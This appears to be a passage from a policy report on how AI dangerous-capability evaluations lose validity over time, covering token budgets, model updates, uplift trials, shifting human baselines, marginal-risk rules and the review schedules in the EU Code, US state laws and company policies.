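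### Larger budgets per task

Testers usually cap the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) a model may use on each task. Until late 2025 the cap made little difference to hacking tests, because models tended to get stuck long before they reached it. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published with the company Irregular in March 2026, found that newer models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual cap.

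Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI describes a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, or 5.4 points per doubling. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher cap cost around $10 on average, which would deter few attackers.

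McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, checked whether larger budgets help as much in other fields. They ran six models well past the budgets that published tests normally use. Dividing each average gain by the number of times the budget doubled gives the last column:

| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
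|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (Hard) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

On TerminalBench, a test of command-line work, models gained nearly as much from each doubling of the token budget as they did on FrontierMath, and all six were still improving at 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is rough, since it comes from only 12 problems and varied a lot between models. The total gain on TerminalBench looks negligible only because the usual budget was already close to the cap. On HealthBench, a budget 625 times larger produced almost no gain.

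Feedback seems to explain part of the difference. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average gain was 15.5 points when models received feedback on whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when they didn't. A hacker usually finds out at once whether an exploit works, whereas someone following a model's laboratory advice may wait days to learn whether it worked. So as computing gets cheaper, results from hacking tests will probably go out of date sooner than results from biology tests.

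McFadyen and colleagues also used AISI's data on 71 hacking tasks, where all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. Those scores are lower limits, because nobody knows where they would level off.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect of the token cap on a model's time horizon, here the length of task at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon of the best current models from about 2 hours to 14. AISI had found that the best horizon doubled every 4.7 months with the lower cap, so raising the cap had the same effect as about 13 months of progress at that rate. The 14-hour figure may be an extrapolation, because AISI had earlier said that its longest task was 12 hours.

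A cap on tokens cuts off long tasks first. An agent uses millions of tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, and billions on a week's work. Newer models also gain more from a larger token budget, so over the past year the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with the higher cap. A tester who used the low-budget trend to schedule the next test would wait too long.

### Fine-tuning and connections to other systems

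Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% of the original training and sometimes less than 0.01%, according to Davidson and colleagues. They cite an estimate of about $50 million for the computing that trained GPT-4, so 1% would be $500,000 and 0.01% would be $5,000, which a small group or even one person could afford. In one experiment from their survey, a model wrote its own coding puzzles, a computer checked its solutions, and researchers trained it on the correct ones. Training the smallest model this way cost 0.04% as much as its original training and let it overtake a model that had used 22 times as much computing.

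Connecting a model to other software can help as much. Researchers fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion parameters to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools, which took about 0.1% of the computing used to train it. It then beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, though GPT-3 had taken some 20 times as much computing to train.

The scale does not apply when connecting a model to other equipment makes a new kind of task possible. Davidson and colleagues mention a team that connected a model to robotic equipment for synthesising chemicals. No amount of extra training would let a model that only produces text operate a laboratory by itself. A developer that had tested only the chat version would have no result for the combined system, and might never have heard of the people who fine-tuned the model and connected it to the equipment.

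### Unannounced changes to hosted models

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 became much better at it. GPT-4 also became less willing to answer sensitive questions and better at questions that require combining several facts.

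In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor disputed the widespread view that the study proved GPT-4 had got worse. The first version of the study asked only about prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". Neither version was checking for factors. OpenAI's fine-tuning had changed which way the model guessed, and Narayanan and Kapoor saw no evidence that it had lost an ability. They also criticized the coding test, which failed the June version for adding text around its programs and never checked whether the code was right.

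The figures of 84% and 51% come from a revised version of the study that tested both primes and composites, so they are harder to attribute to guessing. But easy composites could account for part of the 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out composites with small factors, some of which a model can spot from the last digit. In *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that it was very hard to say in general whether the models were improving or declining.

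If an update makes a model refuse more often and its score on a test of dangerous knowledge falls, a new prompt or some fine-tuning may bring the ability back. A refusal test measures behaviour directly, so a single update can invalidate a good result.

A model's scores seem to change in steps. *ChatLog* (2023) tested ChatGPT repeatedly over several months. ChatGPT's score on a reading test fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April, and other scores moved between June and July. This suggests that OpenAI had switched versions twice. A monthly check would have caught each change within weeks, but if OpenAI had announced the changes, users could have tested each new version immediately.

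OpenAI already offered snapshots, or fixed copies of a model, in 2023, and the comparison of March with June depended on them. But it kept each one for only a few months. The software developer Willison (2023) doubted that GPT-4 was getting worse and thought the lack of release notes might be the more important issue.

Companies now document more of their changes, as OpenAI did for its August update of GPT-5.6. Outside testers can also keep separate results for each version. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, has one report per model release and gives a measurement date for each chart. It lists five reports dated between 10 and 18 November 2026 alone.

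Two different models can share a name. Anthropic gave AISI two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, and McFadyen and colleagues note that the newer one was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks. Anyone who relied on the older checkpoint's result would have underestimated the newer one. A result can also become outdated when a better scaffold comes out, even if the model's version number stays the same.

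### How large should the safety margin be?

A capability result is only a lower limit on what a model can do, so Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, which means applying safeguards before a model reaches the level the developer considers dangerous. In 2023 Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and considered the threshold reached if the model passed half the tasks. That buffer was the same size however long the company waited before the next test, although a result that has to hold for a year needs a larger buffer than one that has to hold for a month.

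As with a drifting instrument, the tester has to project the value to the end of the interval. Nobody has measured how fast a fixed model's ability grows from all causes combined, but AISI's figures allow a rough estimate for one cause, cheaper tokens. Increasing the token budget twentyfold made one model's horizon seven times longer. If the relationship is a power law, the horizon is proportional to the budget raised to the power 0.65, because $20^{0.65}$ is about 7. Another model's horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours with the same increase, which gives a power of 0.60.

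Suppose that a developer wants safeguards on any model with a hacking horizon above $L$, and that attackers always spend the same amount of money. If the price of tokens falls by a factor $f$ each year, the highest horizon that a model may have today, with $T$ months until the next test, is

$$h_{\max} = L \times f^{-0.65\,T/12}$$

With a limit of 8 hours, this gives:

| Months until the next test | Token price halves each year | Token price falls tenfold each year |
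|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 hours | 7.1 hours |
| 3 | 7.1 hours | 5.5 hours |
| 6 | 6.4 hours | 3.8 hours |
| 12 | 5.1 hours | 1.8 hours |

Gundlach and colleagues put the yearly fall in the price of a given level of performance at tenfold. Much of that fall presumably comes from new models, so the price of running one particular model should fall more slowly. Even if it fell tenfold, that model's horizon would grow 4.5-fold in a year. By comparison, Kinniment and colleagues found that the best public models' horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months as new models come out, which is about tenfold a year.

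The same formula gives the interval when the horizon is known. A model with a 4-hour horizon would reach the 8-hour limit after about 18 months if token prices halve each year, and after about five and a half months if they fall tenfold each year. Testers should use the upper end of the horizon's uncertainty range, and if that is already above the limit, no interval is short enough.

The table leaves out better scaffolds and fine-tuning, which bring sudden gains. Switching scaffolds took Opus 4.5 from 42% to 78% on CORE-Bench, and a similar jump could use up a year's margin in a day. Developers can reduce this risk by testing with the best tools available, including those in their own products, and retesting when a much better one appears.

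Testing at several budgets also helps a result last. AISI recommends reporting a curve of scores across budgets instead of a single score, and is trying to find the smallest budget at which a model stops reaching harder tasks. If the curve runs to 50 million tokens, a developer who tested for attackers with 5 million can look up the new result when the price of tokens falls tenfold, without running new tests. At around $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,500.

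### Models that nobody can recall

The interval in the formula assumes the developer can act on the next result. A developer that hosts its model can retest it, add safeguards or withdraw it, and can monitor what users send and receive. Davidson and colleagues point out that developers who monitor use and respond to it may need a smaller buffer, because they can block a risky enhancement by limiting features or access.

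A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can't do any of this for the copies people have downloaded. Even if a later test reveals a danger, people will keep their copies, and anyone can fine-tune them. The safety margin therefore has to cover the whole period in which the model could still do harm. If that is three years, the formula's 8-hour limit allows a horizon of about 2 hours today if prices halve each year, and only about 5 minutes if they fall tenfold each year. The test before release should also include the kinds of fine-tuning outsiders could afford, since the developer won't get to repeat it.

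Three years may be too cautious. Once stronger models are freely available, an old open-weight model adds little to what an attacker could do anyway, so its margin no longer has to grow. But the developer would have to predict when that will happen before releasing the weights, and couldn't correct a wrong guess afterwards.

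## What happens when the human or model baseline moves?

Many safety claims compare a model with a baseline. The argument that an old open-weight model adds little danger, for example, compares it with what people could do without it. A company may also report that its model helps novices barely more than a web search would, does worse than human experts, or is no more dangerous than models already on the market. If the baseline changes, the same score means something different.

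Suppose 30% of novices complete a dangerous task with a model's help and 10% complete it with ordinary web search. The model's uplift, or improvement over the comparison group, is 20 percentage points. Two years later, search engines answer questions with AI, and 20% of novices succeed with search alone. The public faces more danger than before because more novices can complete the task without the model, yet the same model looks half as dangerous because its uplift has fallen to 10 points.

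Researchers usually measure uplift with a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people by chance to use AI or join a control group. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who had run such studies or were running one. The experts described models that change during a study, baselines that shift and control groups that can easily access AI. One expert complained that people confuse how well users can use a model today, which a trial measures, with how well they will use it after a few years of practice, which a company deciding on a release often needs to know.

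### Developers who would not work without AI

METR nearly lost its control group between two trials with software developers. In the first, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. According to Willison, 16 developers each worked on about 15 tasks. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had cut their time by 20%.

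Willison suspects that AI coding tools take much longer to learn than most people expect. In the trial, 56% of the developers had never used Cursor, the main tool. If Willison is right, the result would have gone out of date as the developers gained practice, even if the AI had stayed the same.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Six months later Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, announced that its data were too unreliable to show how much AI now helps. These are the raw results, where a negative figure means that AI saved time:

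| | First trial | Second trial, returning developers | Second trial, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 | $50 |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

At face value, AI went from slowing developers down to speeding them up, although both newer intervals include zero. METR thinks the real speed-up is probably larger, because developers withheld some of the tasks where AI helps most. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 by hand. Other developers refused to take part, and METR's pay cut probably contributed.

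A few missing tasks can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI saves half an hour on each of seven tasks and eight hours on each of the other three, so it saves 27.5% of the time overall. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, the measured saving is 5%. Recruiting more developers who behave this way would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the estimate.

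Some participants also abandoned tasks once they learned they couldn't use AI, and one completed none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made their recorded times hard to interpret. People may also have become slower at working without AI. One participant compared working that way to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. If unaided work has slowed down, AI will look more helpful even if it hasn't improved.

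METR considered several alternatives, including records of real work and shorter trials with higher pay. It could also assign each developer to work either always or never with AI. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but METR expects that more of them would refuse to take part.

In November, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reported on a pilot in which every participant used AI. They had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster and were randomly assigned Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. With this design, nobody has to work without AI, and developers can't hold back tasks because the task is set for them. But the result doesn't show how much either model helps compared with no AI. Fable 5's total speed-up would be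 3.6-fold if Opus 4.6 doubles people's speed, but 1.8-fold if Opus 4.6 doesn't help at all.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In biology, researchers have managed to keep a control group from using AI for a whole summer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and received safety training but no teaching in laboratory methods.

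The 76 people in the control group could use search engines, scientific databases, online textbooks and YouTube, and read forums but not post in them. Firewalls blocked chatbots and the AI summaries in search results, and participants had no email or messaging. The other 77 had the same resources plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

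Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which is not a significant difference. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore doesn't rule out that even the models of mid-2025 double that chance.

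The trial was less informative than planned because the researchers had overestimated the baseline. They had expected 18.8% of the control group to complete the core tasks, and experts and skilled forecasters surveyed separately had predicted 12.0%. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. But the control group did much better than expected at growing cells. A company that asks experts to guess what unaided novices can do, instead of testing some, could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

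Such a finding may not hold for long. The AI group began with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 came out about two weeks before the trial ended and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before, and participants got access to both. The paper appeared six months after the last session. Hong and colleagues caution against using the result to estimate worst-case risk, because newer biology tools make fewer errors and novices will learn to get more out of AI. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

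*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) notes that even a change in the user interface could raise or lower uplift. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends treating a single trial as evidence about one configuration. By that standard, Hong and colleagues' trial supports the claim that mid-2025 models gave lightly trained novices modest help with most tasks, but it can't justify releasing a model in late 2026.

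The result can also go out of date sooner for some tasks than for others. In one task, the models often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, which removed much of their advantage. A new model that gets these right would be a reason to repeat that task at once, even if the trial was recent. Results may stay valid longer for tasks that rely on dexterity or on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, because these skills depend less on what a chatbot knows.

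### Control groups whose web search contains AI

Hong and colleagues could block AI because they supplied the computers and the participants worked on site. Even so, four of the 76 people in the control group later reported using AI occasionally. In a trial that people do at home, many more might use it.

Let $p_1$ be the success rate with AI, $p_0$ the rate without it, and $c$ the share of the control group that secretly gets as much help from AI as the AI group does. The trial then measures an uplift of

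$$(1-c)(p_1-p_0)$$

If 30% of people succeed with AI and 10% succeed without it, but 30% of the control group uses AI anyway, the measured uplift is 14 percentage points instead of 20. The trial would need about twice as many participants to detect the smaller uplift. Leakage from four of the 76 people in the control group would shrink the uplift by about 5% at most, so it can't explain why Hong and colleagues found so little.

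AI that everyone has is harder to deal with. Search engines now put AI answers above their links, so a control group that doesn't see those answers uses a web that most people no longer see. If the group does see them, the trial measures what a chatbot adds to the AI already in search. Paskov and colleagues note that everyday use of AI makes it difficult even to specify the control group.

The right control group depends on the decision. A government that wants to know how much AI as a whole has raised the danger needs a control group with no AI at all. A company that wants to know what its new chatbot adds needs a control group that can use the search engine with its existing AI features. In the example at the start of the section, the first comparison gives an uplift of 20 points and the second gives 10. A trial with three groups (search without AI, search with AI and the new model) could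 measure both, but would need about 50% more participants.

Firewalls also can't remove what people have already learned from AI. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* assumes that most such studies will recruit college students, who probably already know AI systems well. Future control groups may therefore do better than the 2025 group, even behind the same firewall.

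### How expert baselines age

Many expert baselines are imprecise from the start. OpenAI's virology threshold, for example, is a score that beats roughly 28 of 36 experts. If those 36 were a random sample of virologists, a model at the threshold would outscore between 62% and 88% of the profession. Testing the experts once also doesn't measure how their performance changes.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reports that models passed documented expert baselines on a growing set of well-defined tasks between 2023 and 2026. Once a model scores far above the experts, a small change in their performance no longer affects the verdict, so the baseline's age matters most when the scores are close. If experts have improved since the test, an old baseline will label a model expert-level too early, which at least errs on the side of caution. If they have lost practice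 at working without AI, the old baseline is too high, and a model could match today's experts without reaching it.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that many capability thresholds mention expert-level work without specifying whether the experts can use AI. A baseline from experts who use AI depends partly on which model they use, so it goes out of date whenever a better model comes out. A baseline from unaided experts lasts longer but describes a way of working that is becoming rare.

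Readers often can't tell what a human baseline represents. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) criticises reports that place a model above the human average without defining whose average it is. Its proposed reporting standard for chemical and biological tests asks companies to describe who the experts were, how they were recruited, how they scored, how their test differed from the model's, and how the testers got them to do their best. It asks companies without a human baseline to explain why and offer another comparison. The standard's checklist has no separate item for when the experts took the test or whether they could use AI, though readers need both facts to judge whether a baseline is still valid.

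Experts also write the answers and grade the tests. FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) summarises a talk by Samira Nedungadi of SecureBio, who said that the latest models match or beat the experts on many biology tests. The answer key reflects the experts' consensus, which models predict better than any individual expert can. If the consensus is wrong on a tenth of the questions, a model that answers every question correctly will score 90%, while one that has only learned to predict the consensus will score 100%.

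Writing harder questions doesn't solve this, because experts disagree on the answers at the edge of their field. In SecureBio's Predictive Bio Bench, the model instead reads a description of an experiment that scientists have run but not published, and predicts the result, so no expert has to judge the answer. Experts can still provide a human baseline by making their own predictions, and it would measure their grasp of biology rather than their agreement with colleagues.

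### Comparing a new model with released ones

A company can avoid human baselines by comparing its new model with an earlier one. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 5, relying on its assessment of a model that was at least as capable. Comparing a new model with one at least as capable is fairly safe if the company tested the earlier model thoroughly and that assessment still holds.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, also allows such comparisons. Its safety chapter requires independent outside evaluators to test a model. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company can claim an exemption if it shows that the model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. The company has to compare the two models' benchmark results and other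 characteristics, such as architecture, and it will usually have this information only for its own models.

The *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a related exemption. Companies sometimes have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports, but not for a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer".

Similar benchmark scores can be misleading, though. At the Seoul workshop, Noam Brown of OpenAI cited a cybersecurity test on which GPT-5.5 scored 82% and its predecessor 79%. The newer model was much better in practice, but the older one had used more thinking time on each answer, which hid most of the difference. Anyone who claims that two models are similar should therefore compare them at several levels of thinking time, giving both models the same amount at each level.

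Differences can accumulate when the reference model changes. If model B qualifies because it resembles A, and C because it resembles B, C may differ a good deal from A, the only one that outsiders tested. Comparing every new model with A would prevent this.

### Small steps and total risk

A company can go further and judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that from models already on the market. The main objection is that total risk can keep growing even if every release passes, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next.

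Suppose that the models on the market today create a 1% chance of a disaster each year, and that companies may release any model that raises the existing risk by no more than a tenth. If every release uses the full allowance, the risk grows like this:

| Releases | Yearly risk | Increase over the previous model | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10% | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 1.46% | 10% | 46% |
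| 5 | 1.61% | 10% | 61% |
| 12 | 3.14% | 10% | 214% |
| 24 | 9.85% | 10% | 885% |

If several companies each release a few models a year, 24 releases might take only two years. A rule that limited the total increase since the start to 50% would have stopped the fifth release.

A developer could reply that it controls only the risk it adds. After twelve releases, a company that holds back the thirteenth prevents an increase of about 0.3 percentage points, but the existing 3.1% remains. Its customers lose a useful product, and attackers keep using the models they have. This argument is good when the existing models are as useful to attackers as the new one and will stay available.

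But some developer also controlled each of the earlier steps. Two companies could take turns releasing models, and each could truthfully say every time that it had added only a tenth. The reply may justify one company's decision, but not using the rule for the whole industry. Regulators and companies that have agreed to act together can limit the total, so they should look at it as well.

The market can also become safer. If a company withdraws a hosted model or strengthens its safeguards, any release that relied on comparison with that model adds more risk than its developer calculated. An open-weight model is a more stable baseline because nobody can recall it.

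Imprecise tests make the ratchet harder to notice. Suppose a model responds unsafely to 4% of harmful requests, and that rate rises by a quarter with each new version. To have an 80% chance of detecting the first increase, from 4% to 5%, a company would need to test each model on about 6,700 requests. With a few hundred, it would probably find no significant difference at any step. After five steps the rate would be 12.2%, and the company would need only about 170 requests per model to have the same chance of detecting the difference from the original.

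### A fixed historical baseline

The alternative is to compare every model with one dated starting point, so that small increases visibly add up. METR did this when it studied whether AI is speeding up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. If the pace had doubled evenly over four quarters, each quarter would have been only 19% faster than the one before. A comparison of neighbouring quarters could easily have missed that increase, given such wide uncertainty.

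Outsiders need to be able to check the baseline and the evidence of change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers outside the two organisations therefore can't repeat much of the comparison.

A fixed baseline works best if the old comparison can be run again. For AI models, this means keeping the original version, its tools and its settings. METR could give some participants Opus 4.6 in every future trial and compare each new model directly with it, instead of chaining speed-ups that each have their own error. METR would need to replace the task once the newest models finish it in minutes.

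Nobody can store a group of novices in the same way, but the records from Hong and colleagues' control group could serve as a baseline for what people could do without AI in the summer of 2025. Five of the 76 people succeeded, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 14%, so only a large improvement in a later trial would stand out. Later participants might also have better equipment, more experience or a different teacher, and in a comparison with the old records, the effects of those advantages would look like effects of AI. Running a small control group alongside each new trial, on the same tasks and behind the same firewall, would help show whether novices' unaided performance had changed.

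## What schedules do laws, companies and test makers use now?

Laws and company policies mostly set intervals of three, six or twelve months. Neither the EU's Code of Practice nor Anthropic's policy bases its intervals on data about how fast tests lose validity. The intervals apply to a company's models or to its safety framework (the document that explains how it manages severe risks), not to the tests themselves.

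### The EU's six-month and twelve-month limits

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is relevant only to a small number of companies with the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. These companies have to assess their safety frameworks within 12 months of putting a model on the market, and every 12 months after that. They also have to give the EU's AI Office an updated Model Report at least every six months for their most capable models. The report explains why the company considers a model's risks acceptable. Each update requires a full risk assessment, though the company may reuse earlier parts that are still appropriate.

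The company can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and "affordances" haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to one already assessed. Affordances include access to tools and computing power, so giving the model a better scaffold or a larger token budget could end the first exemption. But a leaked test, a drifting grader or an old expert baseline doesn't change the model, so the six-month schedule alone wouldn't require the company to check anything.

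The Code covers this gap by requiring a company to update the report early if new developments seriously undermine the external validity of its evaluations, or if testing methods greatly improve. Other triggers include a change in how people use the model and a serious incident involving it or a similar model. The company also has to list in advance the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its argument. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case wanted something similar.

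Under the Code, a company that changes a model on purpose has to finish the new assessment before releasing the change. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, likewise says that companies go through the process before a release or a significant update. For other triggers, the Code requires only that the company finish within "a reasonable amount of time". It is much stricter about reporting incidents, with deadlines from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. It sets no fixed deadline for a new assessment when a company learns that its main biology test has leaked.

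Between full assessments, the company runs lighter tests at points it chooses and justifies. It can define these points by time, training compute, stage of development or the number of people with access. The tests work much like a check set, since a worrying result leads to a deeper assessment. A full evaluation takes longer, and the Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods. A company that reassessed a model every six months would therefore spend about one month in six on testing.

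The Code can become outdated too. The experts who led the drafting recommended reviewing it regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. Their statement appears with the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*. They were also worried about the AI Act's compute threshold, which presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. When the Act passed, only a handful of models were above that line, and the drafters assumed that the safety rules would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would cross it within a few years. A fixed compute threshold therefore flags more and more models that are no longer among the most advanced.

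According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's enforcement powers start on 2 August 2026, but companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. A company that released a model in July 2025 therefore has about two years to comply, which is longer than the 14 months FrontierMath Tier 4 took to go from new to saturated.

### Yearly reviews in US state laws

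California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The framework must explain how the developer decides which modifications are substantial, so each company sets its own threshold for a new report. For risks from models a company uses internally, the law requires a summary of any assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company proposes to the state.

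New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also includes a yearly review of the framework. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028.

A yearly review of a framework doesn't necessarily cover the tests it relies on. A company could follow its framework perfectly while using a test that saturated six months earlier. An auditor might miss this if the audit checks only that the company did what it promised and doesn't examine the quality of the evidence.

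### From compute multiples to regular reports

The first company policies tied testing to effective compute, the computing used in training adjusted for improvements in training methods. In September 2023, Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase, and at least every three months to catch improvements made after training. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, required tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The three companies had much the same purpose but chose different multiples, which suggests that they were making rough judgments.

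If effective compute grows by a factor $g$ each year, a rule that requires a test after every $m$-fold increase gives an interval, in months, of

$$T = 12 \times \frac{\ln m}{\ln g}$$

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates a normal year of progress with a threefold increase in compute and a threefold increase in efficiency, or ninefold growth in total. At that rate, the three rules give intervals of 3.8, 7.6 and 9.8 months. The main attraction of a compute trigger is that these intervals adjust to the pace of progress without anyone rewriting the policy. If progress became twice as fast (81-fold a year), each interval would be half as long. Companies added a time limit because a compute trigger misses improvements that need little training, such as better prompts and tools.

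Anthropic's first policy also came close to the reasoning that measurement laboratories use, because its safety buffer was larger than the change expected between tests. Tests were supposed to show that a model would stay below the danger level even with six times as much effective compute. The next test was due after a fourfold increase, which would leave a 1.5-fold margin.

In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it hadn't designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its methods couldn't give confident predictions of this kind. It had relied instead on rough predictions and past observations. The revised policy of October 2024 dropped the sixfold figure because the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to support a precise number.

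The same revision kept the fourfold compute trigger but extended the time limit from three months to six. Anthropic had finished its latest round of tests three days late and said the delay had allowed better work. Its teams had found that a three-month schedule forced them to prioritize frequent tests over thorough tests and better methods. Some evaluations had also lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step before answering.

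This is a sensible reason not to test too often, because a rushed test can miss a danger even if the test is recent. But it concerns how long testing takes, not how long a result stays valid. If a measurement laboratory couldn't calibrate a fast-drifting instrument in time, extending the interval between calibrations wouldn't reduce the drift. The laboratory would have to find a quicker method, add staff or stop relying on the instrument.

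The 2024 revision also stopped naming specific tests in the policy. Anthropic said its most accurate tests changed so often that having the board approve each one in advance was impractical. It had already replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy, although the old policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first. Leaving tests out of the policy makes them easier to update, but outsiders then can't hold the company to any particular test.

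In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy (Anthropic, 2026). It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and the riskiest of those it uses internally. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. If it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those models, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The July 2026 version of the policy has no compute multiple.

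The main schedules compare as follows:

| Rule | Calendar limit | Compute or capability trigger | Event trigger | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Model Report | 6 months, most capable models only | Lighter tests at points the company chooses | Changes to the model or its use, incidents, doubts about the tests | Model |
| EU Code, framework | 12 months | None | Signs that the framework is inadequate | Framework |
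| California's SB 53 | 12 months for the framework; 3 months or another schedule for internal use | None | New or substantially modified model | Framework and models |
| Anthropic, 2023 | 3 months | Fourfold effective compute | None | Model |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 6 months of improvements after training | Fourfold effective compute | None | Model |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 3 to 6 months | Release of a significantly more capable model | Finding that an internal model is significantly riskier | Models and company practices |

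Anthropic has changed the policy itself more often than any of these rules would require. It published nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five in the last four and a half months of that period. Two of those five redefined the threshold at which AI would count as having automated AI research. Anthropic says this threshold has been hard to apply in practice. Risk Reports from the spring and autumn might therefore use different thresholds for similar models.

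### Six months is a long time between models

Companies now release models much more often than these scheduled assessments take place. Within a single six-month period, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, updated it in early August and published a system card for GPT-6 Astra about four weeks later. The release of a company's newest model, rather than the calendar, usually prompts a new assessment.

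Fixed schedules matter more for older models, which people may keep using long after a successor appears. The EU's six-month rule covers only a company's most capable models, so an older model can lose its regular updates as soon as a better one comes out, leaving only those triggered by specific events. But Anthropic's Risk Reports cover every model publicly available on the report's coverage date, so an older model stays on the schedule until the company withdraws it.

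A fixed interval also allows more change as progress speeds up, so a policy that keeps its six-month limit becomes looser. When the time horizons of the best public models doubled every 131 days, they grew 2.6-fold in six months. At the latest doubling time of about 3.6 months, they grow 3.2-fold in six months and 1.8-fold in three.

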